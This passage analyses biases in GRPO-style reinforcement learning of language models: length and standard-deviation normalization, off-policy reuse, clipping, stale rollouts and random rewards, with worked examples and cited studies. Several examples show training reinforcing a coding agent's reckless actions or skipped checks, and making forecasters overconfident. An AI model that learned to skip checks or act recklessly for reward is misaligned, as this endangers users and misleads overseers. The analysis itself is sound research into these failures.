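Hou's experiments compare the variants more directly. They trained OLMo-2, an open model, for 80 steps with groups of eight and two random seeds per variant. One variant divided by a constant where GRPO divides by response length. Dr. GRPO also stopped dividing by the standard deviation. A third variant removed the baseline as well, and a fourth divided by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation.

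Mean accuracy ranged from 49.7% to 53.7% across the four variants. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% in its two runs, and standard GRPO reached 52.6% in its only run. Hou concludes that the choice of variant doesn't matter much at this scale. However, the 4-point range is more than twice the largest difference between two seeds of the same variant, 1.8 points, so some of the variants may really differ. GRPO and Dr. GRPO scored closer together, and there are too few runs to tell whether one is better.

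The weights imply a small difference. With groups of eight, no prompt gets more than 1.43 times the weight of one of medium difficulty, and this model started with a success rate of about 18%. The experiment provides little evidence about larger groups or training sets with many nearly impossible problems, where the weights differ more. It also measured only accuracy, not how often the models guessed.

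### Dividing by the length of the response

Standard GRPO also averages the update over the tokens of each response, which effectively divides every token's advantage by the response's length. This second division can break the cancellation within a single prompt. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-like Training*, found that it favours short responses among correct ones and penalizes long responses less among incorrect ones, which encourages the model to write longer responses when it is wrong.

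Suppose a model solves a prompt 10% of the time overall, and its first token determines how it will answer. One opening leads to a 100-token guess that is right 25% of the time. Another, equally common, leads to 1,000 tokens of reasoning that is right 60% of the time. How strongly training reinforces each opening depends on how far its success rate exceeds the prompt's average.

| Opening | Success rate above average | Divided by length |
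|---|---|---|
| Guess, 100 tokens | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| Reasoning, 1,000 tokens | 0.50 | 0.0005 |

Without the division, the opening that leads to reasoning is reinforced more than three times as strongly as the guess, but with it, the guess is reinforced three times as strongly as the reasoning. The standard deviation doesn't affect this comparison because it is the same for every rollout in a group.

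Dividing by length can reverse the direction of the average update. Suppose the coding agent's first token determines whether it will be careful or reckless. Careful rollouts take 500 tokens, reckless successes take 100, and reckless failures take 1,000 because the agent keeps trying to repair the damage. The last column below divides each contribution by length and multiplies it by 500, so that careful rollouts keep their original values.

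| Rollout | Tokens | Contribution to reckless logit | After adjusting for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless success | 100 | +0.0221 | +0.1104 |
| Reckless failure | 1,000 | −0.0605 | −0.0302 |
| Careful success | 500 | −0.0442 | −0.0442 |
| Careful failure | 500 | +0.0346 | +0.0346 |
| Average | | −0.0480 | +0.0706 |

Reckless rollouts still succeed half as often as careful ones, but the average update now makes recklessness more likely. More sampling would not fix this, because the error is in the average. The neutrality proof fails because a rollout's weight now depends on its length as well as on whether it succeeded.

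If length depended only on whether the answer was right, the proof would still hold. All successes would have one weight and all failures another, so dividing by length would change the size of the average update but not its direction. The bias arises because some ways of acting produce longer answers than others, even when the outcome is the same.

Failures do tend to be longer. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) found that a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, averaged about 3,500 tokens for correct responses on MATH-500 and about 11,500 for incorrect ones. If the ratio of failure length to success length were the same for both of the coding agent's actions, recklessness would still decline. The reversal requires reckless attempts in particular to succeed quickly or fail slowly.

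Fatemi and colleagues dispute part of Liu and colleagues' explanation. They argue that length affects the total loss less simply, because a longer response has a larger divisor but also more tokens to add up. For a choice made in a single token, however, the extra tokens don't offset the larger divisor, because that token appears once and its advantage is divided by the full length. Their own theorem also implies that, when two correct responses have the same advantage, the first token of the shorter one is generally reinforced more strongly.

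*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) considers the bias more pronounced in GSPO than in GRPO, where it is "not very significant" because the contributions of correct and incorrect responses roughly balance. But that balance doesn't prevent the reversal in the coding-agent example, where the advantages also average zero before the division by length. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) gives some evidence that the bias often matters little in practice. It compared training on correct responses with training on incorrect ones, and found the same trends with standard GRPO and with a version that corrects the length bias.

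Liu and colleagues introduced Dr. GRPO, which removes both divisions. It can instead divide by a constant, such as the maximum response length, to keep the scale of the updates manageable without favouring any response. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH with GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented this growth and made incorrect responses on the test problems substantially shorter, while preserving accuracy.

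They also found the same division by length in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, although PPO's formula doesn't include it. A trainer can therefore have this bias without using GRPO.

Suk and Duan give a reason to keep some adjustment for length. Longer responses have more tokens that contribute to the gradient, so the largest safe step is smaller. But their analysis uses the typical length of responses to a prompt, not the length of each one, so dividing all of a prompt's responses by one number, fixed before sampling, would give the same stability without favouring short guesses. How often short correct answers are lucky is a separate, empirical question.

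## Dividing by the standard deviation when rewards differ in size

When rewards are only right or wrong, they take just two values, so the average update on a single prompt keeps the right direction after GRPO divides by the standard deviation. When rewards can take three or more values, the division can reverse the average update and reinforce an action with a lower average reward. This happens most easily when that action usually earns slightly more than the alternative but occasionally loses a lot.

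*Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation rescales the update without changing its direction if a rollout's effective reward is a straight-line function of its true reward. The effective reward is the rollout's GRPO advantage averaged over all the groups it might appear in. This condition always holds when there are only two possible reward values, but it can fail when there are three.

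### A limit on every penalty

After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, a group's G advantages add up to zero and their squares add up to G. Suppose one rollout has advantage a. The other G − 1 advantages must then add up to −a, so their squares add up to at least a²/(G − 1). This gives

a² + a²/(G − 1) ≤ G,

which means that a can't be larger than √(G − 1) in size. In a group of eight the limit is 2.65, so a rare disaster counts about the same however bad it is.

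Suppose a safe action always earns 0, while a risky one earns 1 with probability 0.95 and −30 with probability 0.05. The risky action's average reward is −0.55, so training should discourage it. A single logit controls the choice, the policy picks each action half the time, and a group of eight rollouts contains four of each action. The table shows how the group's average update changes the risky logit at a learning rate of 1.

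| Losses in the group | Probability | Standard deviation | Update without division | Update with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.5% | 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| 1 | 17.1% | 10.1 | −1.69 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 1.4% | 13.1 | −3.63 | −0.28 |
| Average | | | −0.14 | +0.37 |

Dividing by the standard deviation reverses the sign of the average because a loss raises the standard deviation of its group. GRPO divides the update from a group with one loss by about 10, and the update from a group with no losses by 0.5. Relative to the safe action, the effective reward is +1.67 for a win and −1.76 for a loss. A loss therefore counts about as much as a win, although it is thirty times larger.

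If we change the loss from −30 to −30,000, the average update without dividing by the standard deviation falls from −0.14 to −375. With the division, it falls only from +0.375 to +0.371. In these evenly split groups, GRPO reinforces the risky action however large the loss is, as long as fewer than about 25% of risky attempts end in a loss.

When luck is independent across rollouts, larger groups reduce the bias, because the standard deviation depends less on whether any one rollout ended badly. *SocialRL* (2026) proves that the bias then shrinks in proportion to 1/G, where G is the number of rollouts in the group. The next table gives the average normalized update in the example for groups of different sizes, with half the rollouts in each group risky.

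| Rollouts sharing one standard deviation | Average update to the risky logit |
|---|---|
| 8 | +0.37 |
| 16 | +0.29 |
| 64 | +0.07 |
| 128 | −0.003 |
| 512 | −0.026 |
| Very many | −0.029 |

At the conventional group sizes of 8 and 16, training clearly moves in the wrong direction. Even groups of 64 rollouts aren't large enough here, because about one in five still contains no loss.

### Small gains and rare large wins

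This happens even when losses aren't catastrophic, as long as they are large compared with the usual gain. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes a common case in which a trainer encourages short answers by reducing the reward slightly for every token of reasoning. When all the answers in a group are correct, their rewards differ only by this small penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges these differences into advantages comparable to those between right and wrong answers.

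Suppose careful attempts always succeed but are longer, so they earn 0.99. Attempts that skip a check earn 1 if they succeed and 0 if they fail. They fail 5% of the time, so they earn 0.95 on average, which is worse. But a skipped check usually earns 0.01 more than a careful attempt and occasionally earns 0.99 less. In evenly split groups of eight, the average update to the logit for skipping is −0.01 without dividing by the standard deviation and +0.37 with it. With the division, a 1% bonus for brevity can therefore teach a model to skip a check that prevents a 5% failure rate. *Learning When to Think* avoids this problem by subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

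The division has the opposite effect on long shots. With the signs in the first example reversed, the risky action usually loses 1 but earns 30 one time in twenty, for an average of +0.55. The plain policy gradient raises the risky logit by 0.14, while GRPO lowers it by 0.37. A rare large win can't get an advantage above √(G − 1) either, so GRPO discourages a gamble that is worth taking. When rewards differ in size, normalization favours actions with frequent small gains and rare large losses, and disfavours those with rare large gains.

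Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that, in groups of two, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. Training then favours whichever action earns the higher reward more often, regardless of the margin.

They also tested whether the division changes the final policy, using a reward for varied answers that depends on the rest of the group. For groups of four, they calculated that a model would give the best answer 87.5% of the time if trained without the division and 68.6% if trained with it. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with the division reached 69.5%. Their reward involves no rare disasters, but the result shows that the division can change what a real language model finally learns as well as how fast it trains.

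### Why GRPO makes forecasters overconfident

Overconfident forecasts also produce small gains and rare large losses. Bereket and Leskovec compared GRPO with other methods on the simulated yes-or-no questions described earlier and on data from a CRISPR screen, an experiment that turns down genes one at a time. In the CRISPR task, Qwen3-4B read a gene's name and a list of 15 marker genes for a cell trait, then gave a probability between 1% and 99% that turning down the gene would strongly affect the trait. They tested the model on genes that were absent from training.

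Both tasks used the logarithmic reward described earlier. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies, while accuracy depends only on whether a prediction is on the right side of 50%.

| Method | Calibration error, simulated | Calibration error, CRISPR | Accuracy, simulated | Accuracy, CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 75% | 67% |
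| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE leave-one-out | 0.002 | 0.040 | 75% | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 75% | 67% |

In the simulation, GRPO ended up predicting 1% for every category with a true rate below one half and 99% for every category above it. Accuracy didn't fall, so anyone tracking only accuracy would have missed the problem. But dividing by the standard deviation made the models worse at ranking cases. The chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen "no" case fell from 82% to 75% in the simulation and from 72% to 69% on the CRISPR data.

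Each question here has a single recorded answer, so all rollouts in a group share one random outcome. In the earlier question, the true rate is 70%, and the model might predict either 70% or 99%. The 99% prediction scores 0.35 higher than the 70% prediction after a "yes" and 3.40 lower after a "no". On average it scores 0.78 lower, so an unbiased update discourages it.

Within each group, however, there are only two reward values, one for each prediction. After the division, the advantages have the same size whether the answer was "yes" or "no". The 99% prediction therefore gets a positive advantage in seven groups out of ten and an equally large negative one in the other three, so GRPO reinforces it. Larger groups don't help, because every rollout in a group is scored against the same answer.

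Bereket and Leskovec give a more general explanation for models that choose among many predictions. When predictions are spread evenly between 1% and 99%, rewards vary equally whether the answer is "yes" or "no", and the advantages are nearly right. Once most predictions are above 50%, rewards vary more when the answer is "no". Dividing by the standard deviation then shrinks the penalties for overconfidence more than the gains. More extreme predictions make this imbalance worse, so the model drifts further towards certainty.

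In their derivation, they assume large groups and ignore the link between a group's mean and its standard deviation. However, they found the same bias when they estimated the advantages by simulation with groups of 1,000. They also found it when they replaced the logarithm with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome.

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to questions with several possible answers. It proves that, in very large groups, the target of the normalized update is a distorted set of probabilities. To find them, we divide each answer's true probability by the standard deviation of the rewards the group would get if that answer came up, then rescale the results to add up to one.

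If half the predictions in the 70% example are 70% and half are 99%, the standard deviation is 0.17 after a "yes" and 1.70 after a "no". GRPO then updates the model as if the true rate were about 96%. With more than two answers, the distortion can also make forecasts too cautious or shift probability from one answer to another. The distortion disappears only when the standard deviation is the same for every answer.

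### Forecasting real events

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, dropped the division when they trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The model saw each of 10,000 questions once, in chronological order, with news headlines from before the forecast date. Its reward was the negative Brier score. They argued that the division removes the asymmetry between gains and penalties that discourages overconfident forecasts.

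With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. For example, it gave a probability of zero that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. With the same settings but without dividing by the standard deviation, only 7.9% were in those ranges. The share of extreme forecasts doesn't measure error by itself, because some events are almost certain. Forecasts of exactly 0 or 1 are harder to defend, especially as the reasoning that led to them sometimes included doubts.

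The model trained without the division sometimes switched between English and Chinese or produced gibberish. Turtel and colleagues then trained on about 100,000 questions, most of them synthetic, and added penalties for such text. The table shows results on 1,265 later questions. Lower is better for both measures.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
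| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

ReMax also subtracts a baseline without dividing by the standard deviation. Both trained forecasters were better calibrated than o1, a much larger model, although neither matched the market. In a simulation that bet one share on every question, GRPO without the division cost $428 and made a $54 profit. Training without the division can therefore produce useful forecasts, but the table has no standard GRPO run at the same scale for comparison.

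Ye and colleagues made that comparison with GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model that searched news articles for its own evidence. They trained it with the Brier score and with the logarithmic score, each with and without the division. Under both rewards, the division made both scores steadily worse during training, while accuracy on the most likely outcome did not differ significantly. Calibration accounted for most of the decline, and the forecasts were again too extreme. In both this experiment and the CRISPR one, measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the overconfidence.

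### Penalties for unsafe behaviour

Penalizing unsafe actions also creates rewards with small steady gains and rare large losses. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that adjust the weight of such penalties automatically, raising it when violations exceed a target rate and lowering it when they fall below. If the trainer adds the penalty to the reward before dividing by the standard deviation, a larger weight also increases the standard deviation, which cancels part of the intended effect.

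Their remedy is to normalize the task reward and the violations separately, then combine them using the weights. Suppose the risky action in the first example always earns 1 for the task and, in 5% of attempts, also causes a violation with a penalty of 31. Combining the two before dividing by the standard deviation again gives the wrong update, +0.37, and a larger penalty barely changes it. Normalizing them separately gives +0.50 from the task and −0.037 times the penalty weight from the violations. With a weight of 31, the total is −0.63, which correctly discourages the risky action.

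Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that separate normalization doesn't exactly restore the original objective. In the example, the risky action has the higher average reward if the penalty is below 20, but training with separate normalization discourages it once the penalty exceeds about 13.7.

Girgis and colleagues tested both approaches on a driving benchmark, using a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters and a target of 99% compliance with three safety rules. When they combined rewards and penalties first, compliance stayed below the target, even though the weight on staying within the drivable area rose almost to its maximum and the weight on the task reward fell towards zero. The bounded-penalty calculation suggests this happened because only the task reward differs between rollouts in a group with no violations, so dividing by the standard deviation restores it to full size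 however small its weight is.

Normalizing each reward separately gave 92.8% compliance with the drivable-area rule, compared with 88.7% when combining the rewards first. The overall driving score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.743 to 0.774. On a harder set of synthetic scenes, it rose from 0.436 to 0.516.

Combining rewards and penalties before normalizing can also make a system too cautious. Girgis and colleagues trained an agent to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding lava and keeping its battery charged, and allowed a 1% rate of each violation. Combining first drove both rates almost to zero early in training, even though the penalty weights were small. The agent earned a reward only when it reached the goal, so in many early groups the rollouts probably differed only in their penalties, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarged those differences. *SafeDojo* (2026), which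 trains robots, also normalizes task rewards and safety costs separately.

### Keeping steps stable without the distortion

The best argument for dividing by the standard deviation is that it adjusts the step size to each prompt. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) prove that with right-or-wrong rewards, the variance of a prompt's rewards limits how sharply its gradient can change. A trainer can therefore safely take longer steps on prompts where the rewards vary little, and the division does this automatically. In a simplified model with exact gradients, where learning one prompt doesn't affect another, the division gives a better guarantee of convergence if the average standard deviation is below 0.4.

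They tested the idea by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on grade-school mathematics. After 300 steps, GRPO with division by the standard deviation was about 3 percentage points ahead of GRPO without it on easy problems and about 7 points ahead on hard ones. The gap had narrowed by step 500. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems, the division made no measurable difference across three runs per method.

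This evidence comes from right-or-wrong rewards, so it doesn't show that the benefit outweighs the distortion when rewards differ in size. The division can also make training less stable. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that when part of the reward is noise, the error the noise adds to GRPO's update is inversely proportional to the prompt's reward variance. When a prompt's rewards are nearly equal, the division may therefore amplify mostly noise.

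The simplest remedy is to remove the division, which works best when rewards have a limited range. Turtel and colleagues note that this was safer in their case because the Brier score lies between 0 and 1. Without the division, a reward of −30,000 would produce an enormous step. Gradient-norm clipping would then shorten the step, which again limits how much a large loss can affect the policy.

Another option is to subtract the group mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. *TRiMS* (2026) does this to stop rare successes from producing very large updates. In the first example, 64 groups of eight would share one standard deviation, as in the row for 512 rollouts, and the average update would have the right sign. This also helps with forecasts, because one question's answer has little effect on the batch's standard deviation. But the batch must usually contain several losses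 for this to work, so a disaster that happens once in 10,000 attempts would still get too little weight.

This remedy may lose some of the benefit of adjusting to each prompt. In Ge and colleagues' experiments with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation worked better than dividing by the batch's.

A trainer can avoid the bias by dividing by a number that doesn't depend on the current rollouts, such as a constant or an average of standard deviations from earlier batches. This satisfies the theorem's condition that no factor in the update may depend on the sampled rewards. It also keeps step sizes steady as long as typical rewards change slowly, although a single extreme loss would still cause a large step.

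Ge and colleagues propose IS-GRPO, a variant that samples prompts in proportion to the standard deviation of their rewards. In their exact-gradient model, this offsets the extra weight that dividing by the standard deviation gives to prompts whose rewards vary little, so the average update follows the plain gradient. In practice, IS-GRPO still divides by the standard deviation of the group it is scoring, so it corrects the balance between prompts but keeps the limit on penalties within a group.

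Giving extra weight to negative advantages can make the problem worse. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) uses limited, "loss-averse" advantages to stabilize training on instructions with several requirements. If we doubled every negative advantage in the first example, the average update to the risky logit would rise from +0.37 to +0.55. In most groups nothing goes wrong, so the safe rollouts fall below the group mean and would receive most of the extra penalty.

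## Reusing old rollouts, clipping, and training on random rewards

Most of the calculations so far assumed that each update uses rollouts from the current policy. But generating rollouts is slow, so trainers often update the policy several times on one large batch. Some split the batch into parts and update after each part, and some go over the same rollouts several times. Most of these updates are *off-policy*, meaning that an earlier version of the policy produced the data. Old rollouts can't include the failures that the current policy would produce, so a lucky success can be reinforced several times before new failures count against it.

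### Ten steps on one lucky batch

Suppose the coding agent, which is reckless 20% of the time, samples eight rollouts. Two are reckless and both succeed, which has a 9% chance. Four of the six careful rollouts also succeed. With the group's mean reward of 0.75 as the baseline, one step at a learning rate of 1 raises the reckless logit by 0.0625. If the trainer takes ten steps on this batch, the probability of recklessness rises from 20% to 32%. Ten average steps on fresh rollouts would lower it to 15%.

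Other batches contain more reckless failures than expected, and reuse exaggerates those too. Averaged over all batches, recklessness still declines. But taking ten steps on one batch multiplies its noise by ten, while ten fresh batches together produce only about three times the noise of one, because their errors partly cancel. In this two-action example, reuse has exactly the same effect as a learning rate ten times higher, which makes a run more likely to settle on the wrong action.

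Reusing old rollouts can also bias the average update when there are more than two actions. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three actions that earn 0, 0.8 and 1. The old policy chose them 30%, 60% and 10% of the time, so its average reward was 0.58. If the trainer keeps using rollouts from that policy, each step raises the second-best action's logit by 0.132 times the learning rate, but the best action's by only 0.042 times the learning rate. The policy therefore converges on the second-best action.

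Fresh rollouts would prevent this. As the policy improved, its average reward would pass 0.8, and the second action would start to count as worse than average. In the old data the average stays at 0.58, so the second action always counts as better than average.

### What an exact importance ratio corrects

The trainer can correct for old data by weighting each rollout by its *importance ratio*, which is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. Write π for the current policy, π_old for the old one and A for the advantage. The exact gradient is then

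Σ π(y) A(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ π_old(y) × [π(y)/π_old(y)] × A(y) ∇log π(y).

The right-hand side is an average over the old policy's rollouts, so the weighted estimate is unbiased as long as the old policy had some chance of producing every rollout that the current policy might produce. For an agent, the environment's probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio, so they cancel.

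In the three-action example, suppose training has moved the policy to 5%, 85% and 10%, so its average reward is now 0.78. With exact ratios, the average update raises the second action's logit by 0.017 and the best action's by 0.022, so the best action becomes more likely relative to the second. Without the ratios, the updates are still 0.132 and 0.042.

The correction works only if the rollouts haven't already influenced the current policy. Splitting a batch into parts and using each part once meets this condition, but going over the batch again doesn't, because the policy has already adapted to whatever luck the batch contained. In the coding agent's lucky batch, ten steps with exact ratios raise recklessness to 34%, slightly more than ten steps without the ratios. Reweighting can't add the failures missing from the batch, and each step makes the lucky successes more probable, which increases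 their ratios and so their weight in the next step.

### The ratios that trainers actually use

The exact ratio for a long response is the product of its tokens' ratios, which can become extremely large or small. For a 1,000-token response, it is about 21,000 if every token becomes 1% more likely and about 0.00004 if every token becomes 1% less likely. Most trainers instead weight each token by its own ratio, which would be 1.01 or 0.99 here. Yao and colleagues point out that this biases the estimate, although older theory guarantees improvement if the two policies are close enough.

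A token's own ratio corrects only for how often the policy now chooses that token after the same preceding text, not for how often the policy now reaches that text or what it would write next. Suppose an agent used to deploy changes untested and has since learned to check the result and undo any damage. Old rollouts still contain the failures that used to follow deployment, so training on them undervalues the decision to deploy. If the agent has instead become careless after deploying, training on them overvalues it. GSPO corrects whole responses, but it uses the geometric mean of the token ratios, so it too would give 1.01 where the exact ratio is 21,000.

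Even fresh rollouts can be slightly off-policy. Trainers often generate text with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) made one update per group, so every ratio should have been 1. But they computed the old probabilities in the network's evaluation mode and the new ones in its training mode. On 1,057 of 434,000 steps (0.24%), at least one token's ratio was below 0.8 or above 1.2.

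They also sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 95% of the probability. This is a common way to avoid nonsense, but it means the rollouts don't come from exactly the policy whose gradient the trainer computes.

### Clipping by the sign of the advantage

PPO and GRPO limit how far old rollouts can move the policy. They multiply each token's ratio by the advantage, do the same with the ratio clipped to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, and use the smaller result. *When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) separates the cases by the sign of the advantage, A. With that range, a token contributes A × min(ratio, 1.2) if A is positive and A × max(ratio, 0.8) if A is negative. When the limit applies, the contribution is constant, so its gradient is zero.

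| Rollout | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success (positive advantage) | Raises the token's probability | Raises it | No effect |
| Failure (negative advantage) | No effect | Lowers it | Lowers it |

A token that started the batch at 1% probability stops being pushed up once it passes 1.2%, and one that started at 50% stops once it passes 60%. One that started above about 83% never reaches the upper limit, because its probability can't exceed 100%. Clipping therefore limits rare successes more than common behaviours, whether or not the rare success was lucky. The limits reset with each batch, so a behaviour that starts at 1% and grows by the full 20% each time needs about 22 batches to reach 50%.

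DAPO sets the upper clipping limit higher than the lower one, so the probability of rare successes can increase more. With an upper limit of 0.3, a token with a probability of 1% could rise to 1.3% on one batch. Rare good behaviour then spreads faster, but so does rare behaviour that succeeded only by luck.

Clipping never affects the first step on a batch if the software computes both probabilities in the same way, because every ratio is then 1. It also doesn't strictly limit later changes, since a single large step can move a token's ratio well past the limit, and updates to other tokens can push it further through shared weights. In the coding agent's lucky batch, if each action is treated as a single token, recklessness reaches 26% after ten steps with clipping and 34% without it. The reckless successes have no effect once recklessness passes 24%, but the careful failures keep raising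 it slowly.

When a ratio is outside the limits, successes and failures of the same action no longer offset each other as the theorem requires. Suppose earlier steps on a batch have lowered the coding agent's chance of acting recklessly from 20% to 15%, a ratio of 0.75. Clipping then removes the effect of reckless failures but not of lucky reckless successes. With exact ratios, the average update on the rest of the batch would be −0.038. Clipping changes it to +0.010, which makes recklessness more likely instead of less.

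If luck has instead raised recklessness to 25%, clipping removes the lucky successes from the update but keeps the failures. The average update is −0.082, compared with −0.056 without clipping. In both cases the bias moves the policy back towards the one that sampled the batch. This slows a justified decline in recklessness and helps to undo an unjustified rise, but only until the next batch resets the ratios. Bereket and Leskovec found that clipping didn't bias their models' calibration, so the effect can be too small to matter.

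CISPO avoids this one-sided loss by capping the ratio itself and keeping the gradient, so successes and failures beyond the limit both still count.

### What keeps off-policy training stable

Yao and colleagues separated the effect of importance ratios from that of clipping by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics with outdated rollouts. They compared GRPO with a version that didn't divide by the standard deviation, and with another that also left out the importance ratios. All three performed almost identically with the same clipping limits, but REINFORCE without clipping collapsed.

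They then widened the limits from 0.2 on both sides to 0.6 below and 2.0 above, which lets a token's probability rise from 1% to 3% on one batch. Training became faster and remained stable, except when the model could learn only from rollouts of the initial policy. Results were similar for a Llama model learning to use tools.

These experiments suggest that off-policy training works mainly because the policy doesn't move far before it gets new data, not because the ratios remove the bias. Frequent new batches supply the failures that the old ones lacked. But the experiments measured reward, so they don't show how accurately the reinforcement of lucky successes cancelled out during training.

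Yao and colleagues' analysis also shows that the baseline changes the expected gradient when the data are old and the trainer omits the ratios. The theorem assumes that ∇log π(y) averages to zero, which is true only for samples from the current policy. If the trainer lowers the baseline below the group's mean, as a method called AsymRE does, the extra term makes the policy imitate the one that produced the data. With fresh rollouts, the same change would affect only the noise in the gradient estimate.

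### Rollouts from many updates ago

In *asynchronous* training, some machines generate rollouts continuously while others update the policy, so a rollout may be several updates old by the time the trainer uses it. Researchers call this age *staleness*.

Slight staleness doesn't seem to make rollouts worse. *DORA* (2026), which describes an asynchronous training system, found that responses one update old were correct 55.6% of the time, compared with 58.9% for fresh ones, but the gap disappeared among problems of equal difficulty. Stale responses were also longer, with a median of 1,495 tokens compared with 1,015, because long attempts at hard problems are more likely to be unfinished when an update happens. Equal success rates don't show that the updates are unbiased, though, because the trainer can still give successes and failures the wrong weights.

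Discarding old rollouts may also reject harder problems more often, because staleness is linked to difficulty. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) warns of this effect when rollouts are filtered by total age, and separates that age into the time a rollout spends in generation and the time it waits for the trainer.

A filter like this can also break the cancellation on a single task. In the earlier example about response length, reckless failures were the longest rollouts. If an age limit removed exactly those rollouts, every remaining reckless rollout would be a success. The average update to the reckless logit would change from −0.048 to +0.026, and collecting more data wouldn't correct this.

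Greater staleness can destabilize training. *GAC* (2026) found that GRPO lost accuracy with rollouts 16 updates old and collapsed with rollouts 32 updates old. With the paper's correction, which controls how gradients align during training, Qwen3-8B averaged 53.7% on reasoning tests at a staleness of 16, compared with 53.8% with fresh rollouts. Other off-policy methods scored four or five percentage points lower.

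*Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) found that training Llama models became unstable when the staleness of the rollouts multiplied by the learning rate exceeded a roughly constant value, so doubling the staleness halved the highest safe learning rate. This makes sense if the product measures how far the policy has moved since it produced the data. The experiments used ordinary GRPO with clipping, so clipping alone doesn't make old rollouts safe at every learning rate. Some newer methods adjust the learning rate automatically. For example, VCPO, described in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, sets it according to how much independent information remains in the rollouts after weighting.

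### Rewards from a coin toss

Training on random rewards isolates the effect of luck. A coin toss determines whether each response counts as a success, so every way of answering has the same expected reward. If the effects of luck cancelled completely, training would not change the model.

Mao and colleagues prove that the average gradient is exactly zero when rewards are fair coin tosses, because for any group of responses, the opposite set of tosses is equally likely and reverses every advantage. This holds even if the responses come from an old policy, provided the rewards haven't already influenced the current one. The gradient still has variance, which is about 1.76 times as large for groups of four as for groups of eight if the policy and its responses are otherwise the same.

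Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that training on random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 percentage points, from 49.4%. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Accuracy also rose when the chance of a reward was 70%, 30% or 0.1% instead of 50%. When no response was rewarded, no group produced a gradient, so the model didn't change. Llama and OLMo models generally gained nothing from random rewards.

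Much of the improvement came from the model writing Python code more often. Before training, it already wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training on random rewards, it wrote code in over 90% of its answers.

Shao and colleagues point out that if most of the randomly rewarded answers were correct, most of the penalized answers were too, so the effects of rewarding and penalizing correct answers cancel. The correctness of the rewarded answers therefore doesn't explain why random rewards helped.

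### Whether clipping explains the gains

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping. They made eight updates from each batch of 1,024 sampled responses, so clipping could affect every update but the first. They argue that clipping's looser limit on common tokens favours whatever the model already tends to write, such as code. They offered this as a conjecture in 2025 but present it as the explanation in a 2026 revision.

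The researchers tested this by turning clipping off in three ways. They removed it from the software in one, and in the other two they changed the batch sizes so that each batch produced only one update. In the main comparison, random rewards brought no robust improvement without clipping, and code use didn't increase as it had with clipping. But the runs with different batch sizes also made only an eighth as many updates. When the researchers removed clipping from the software and repeated training with other random seeds, results varied widely and some runs reached high accuracy.

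The argument also exaggerates the asymmetry by considering one token at a time. Suppose the model has only two options, at 85% and 15%. The common option has no effective upper limit, but the rare one has limits at 12% and 18%. Clipping therefore starts to pull the policy back when the common option moves more than three percentage points in either direction, above 88% or below 82%.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject the clipping explanation. They repeated the experiment with the same model and settings, and clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. Runs without clipping often improved, while some runs with it got worse. Clipping made outputs less varied, and they became more varied without it, but accuracy could rise in either case. They conclude that clipping mainly keeps training stable. Without clipping, a distilled Llama model improved from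 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps and then collapsed around step 150.

They also calculate that the unclipped part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the part that clipping changes. This doesn't settle the question, because the unclipped part averages zero, so its total grows with the square root of the number of steps, while the total from a constant bias grows in direct proportion to the number of steps. If the bias were one-seventeenth as large, the two totals would be equal after about 300 steps, roughly the length of the original runs. The actual bias could be much smaller, because 17 is a lower limit. The successful runs without clipping are stronger evidence, since they show that a model can improve without it.

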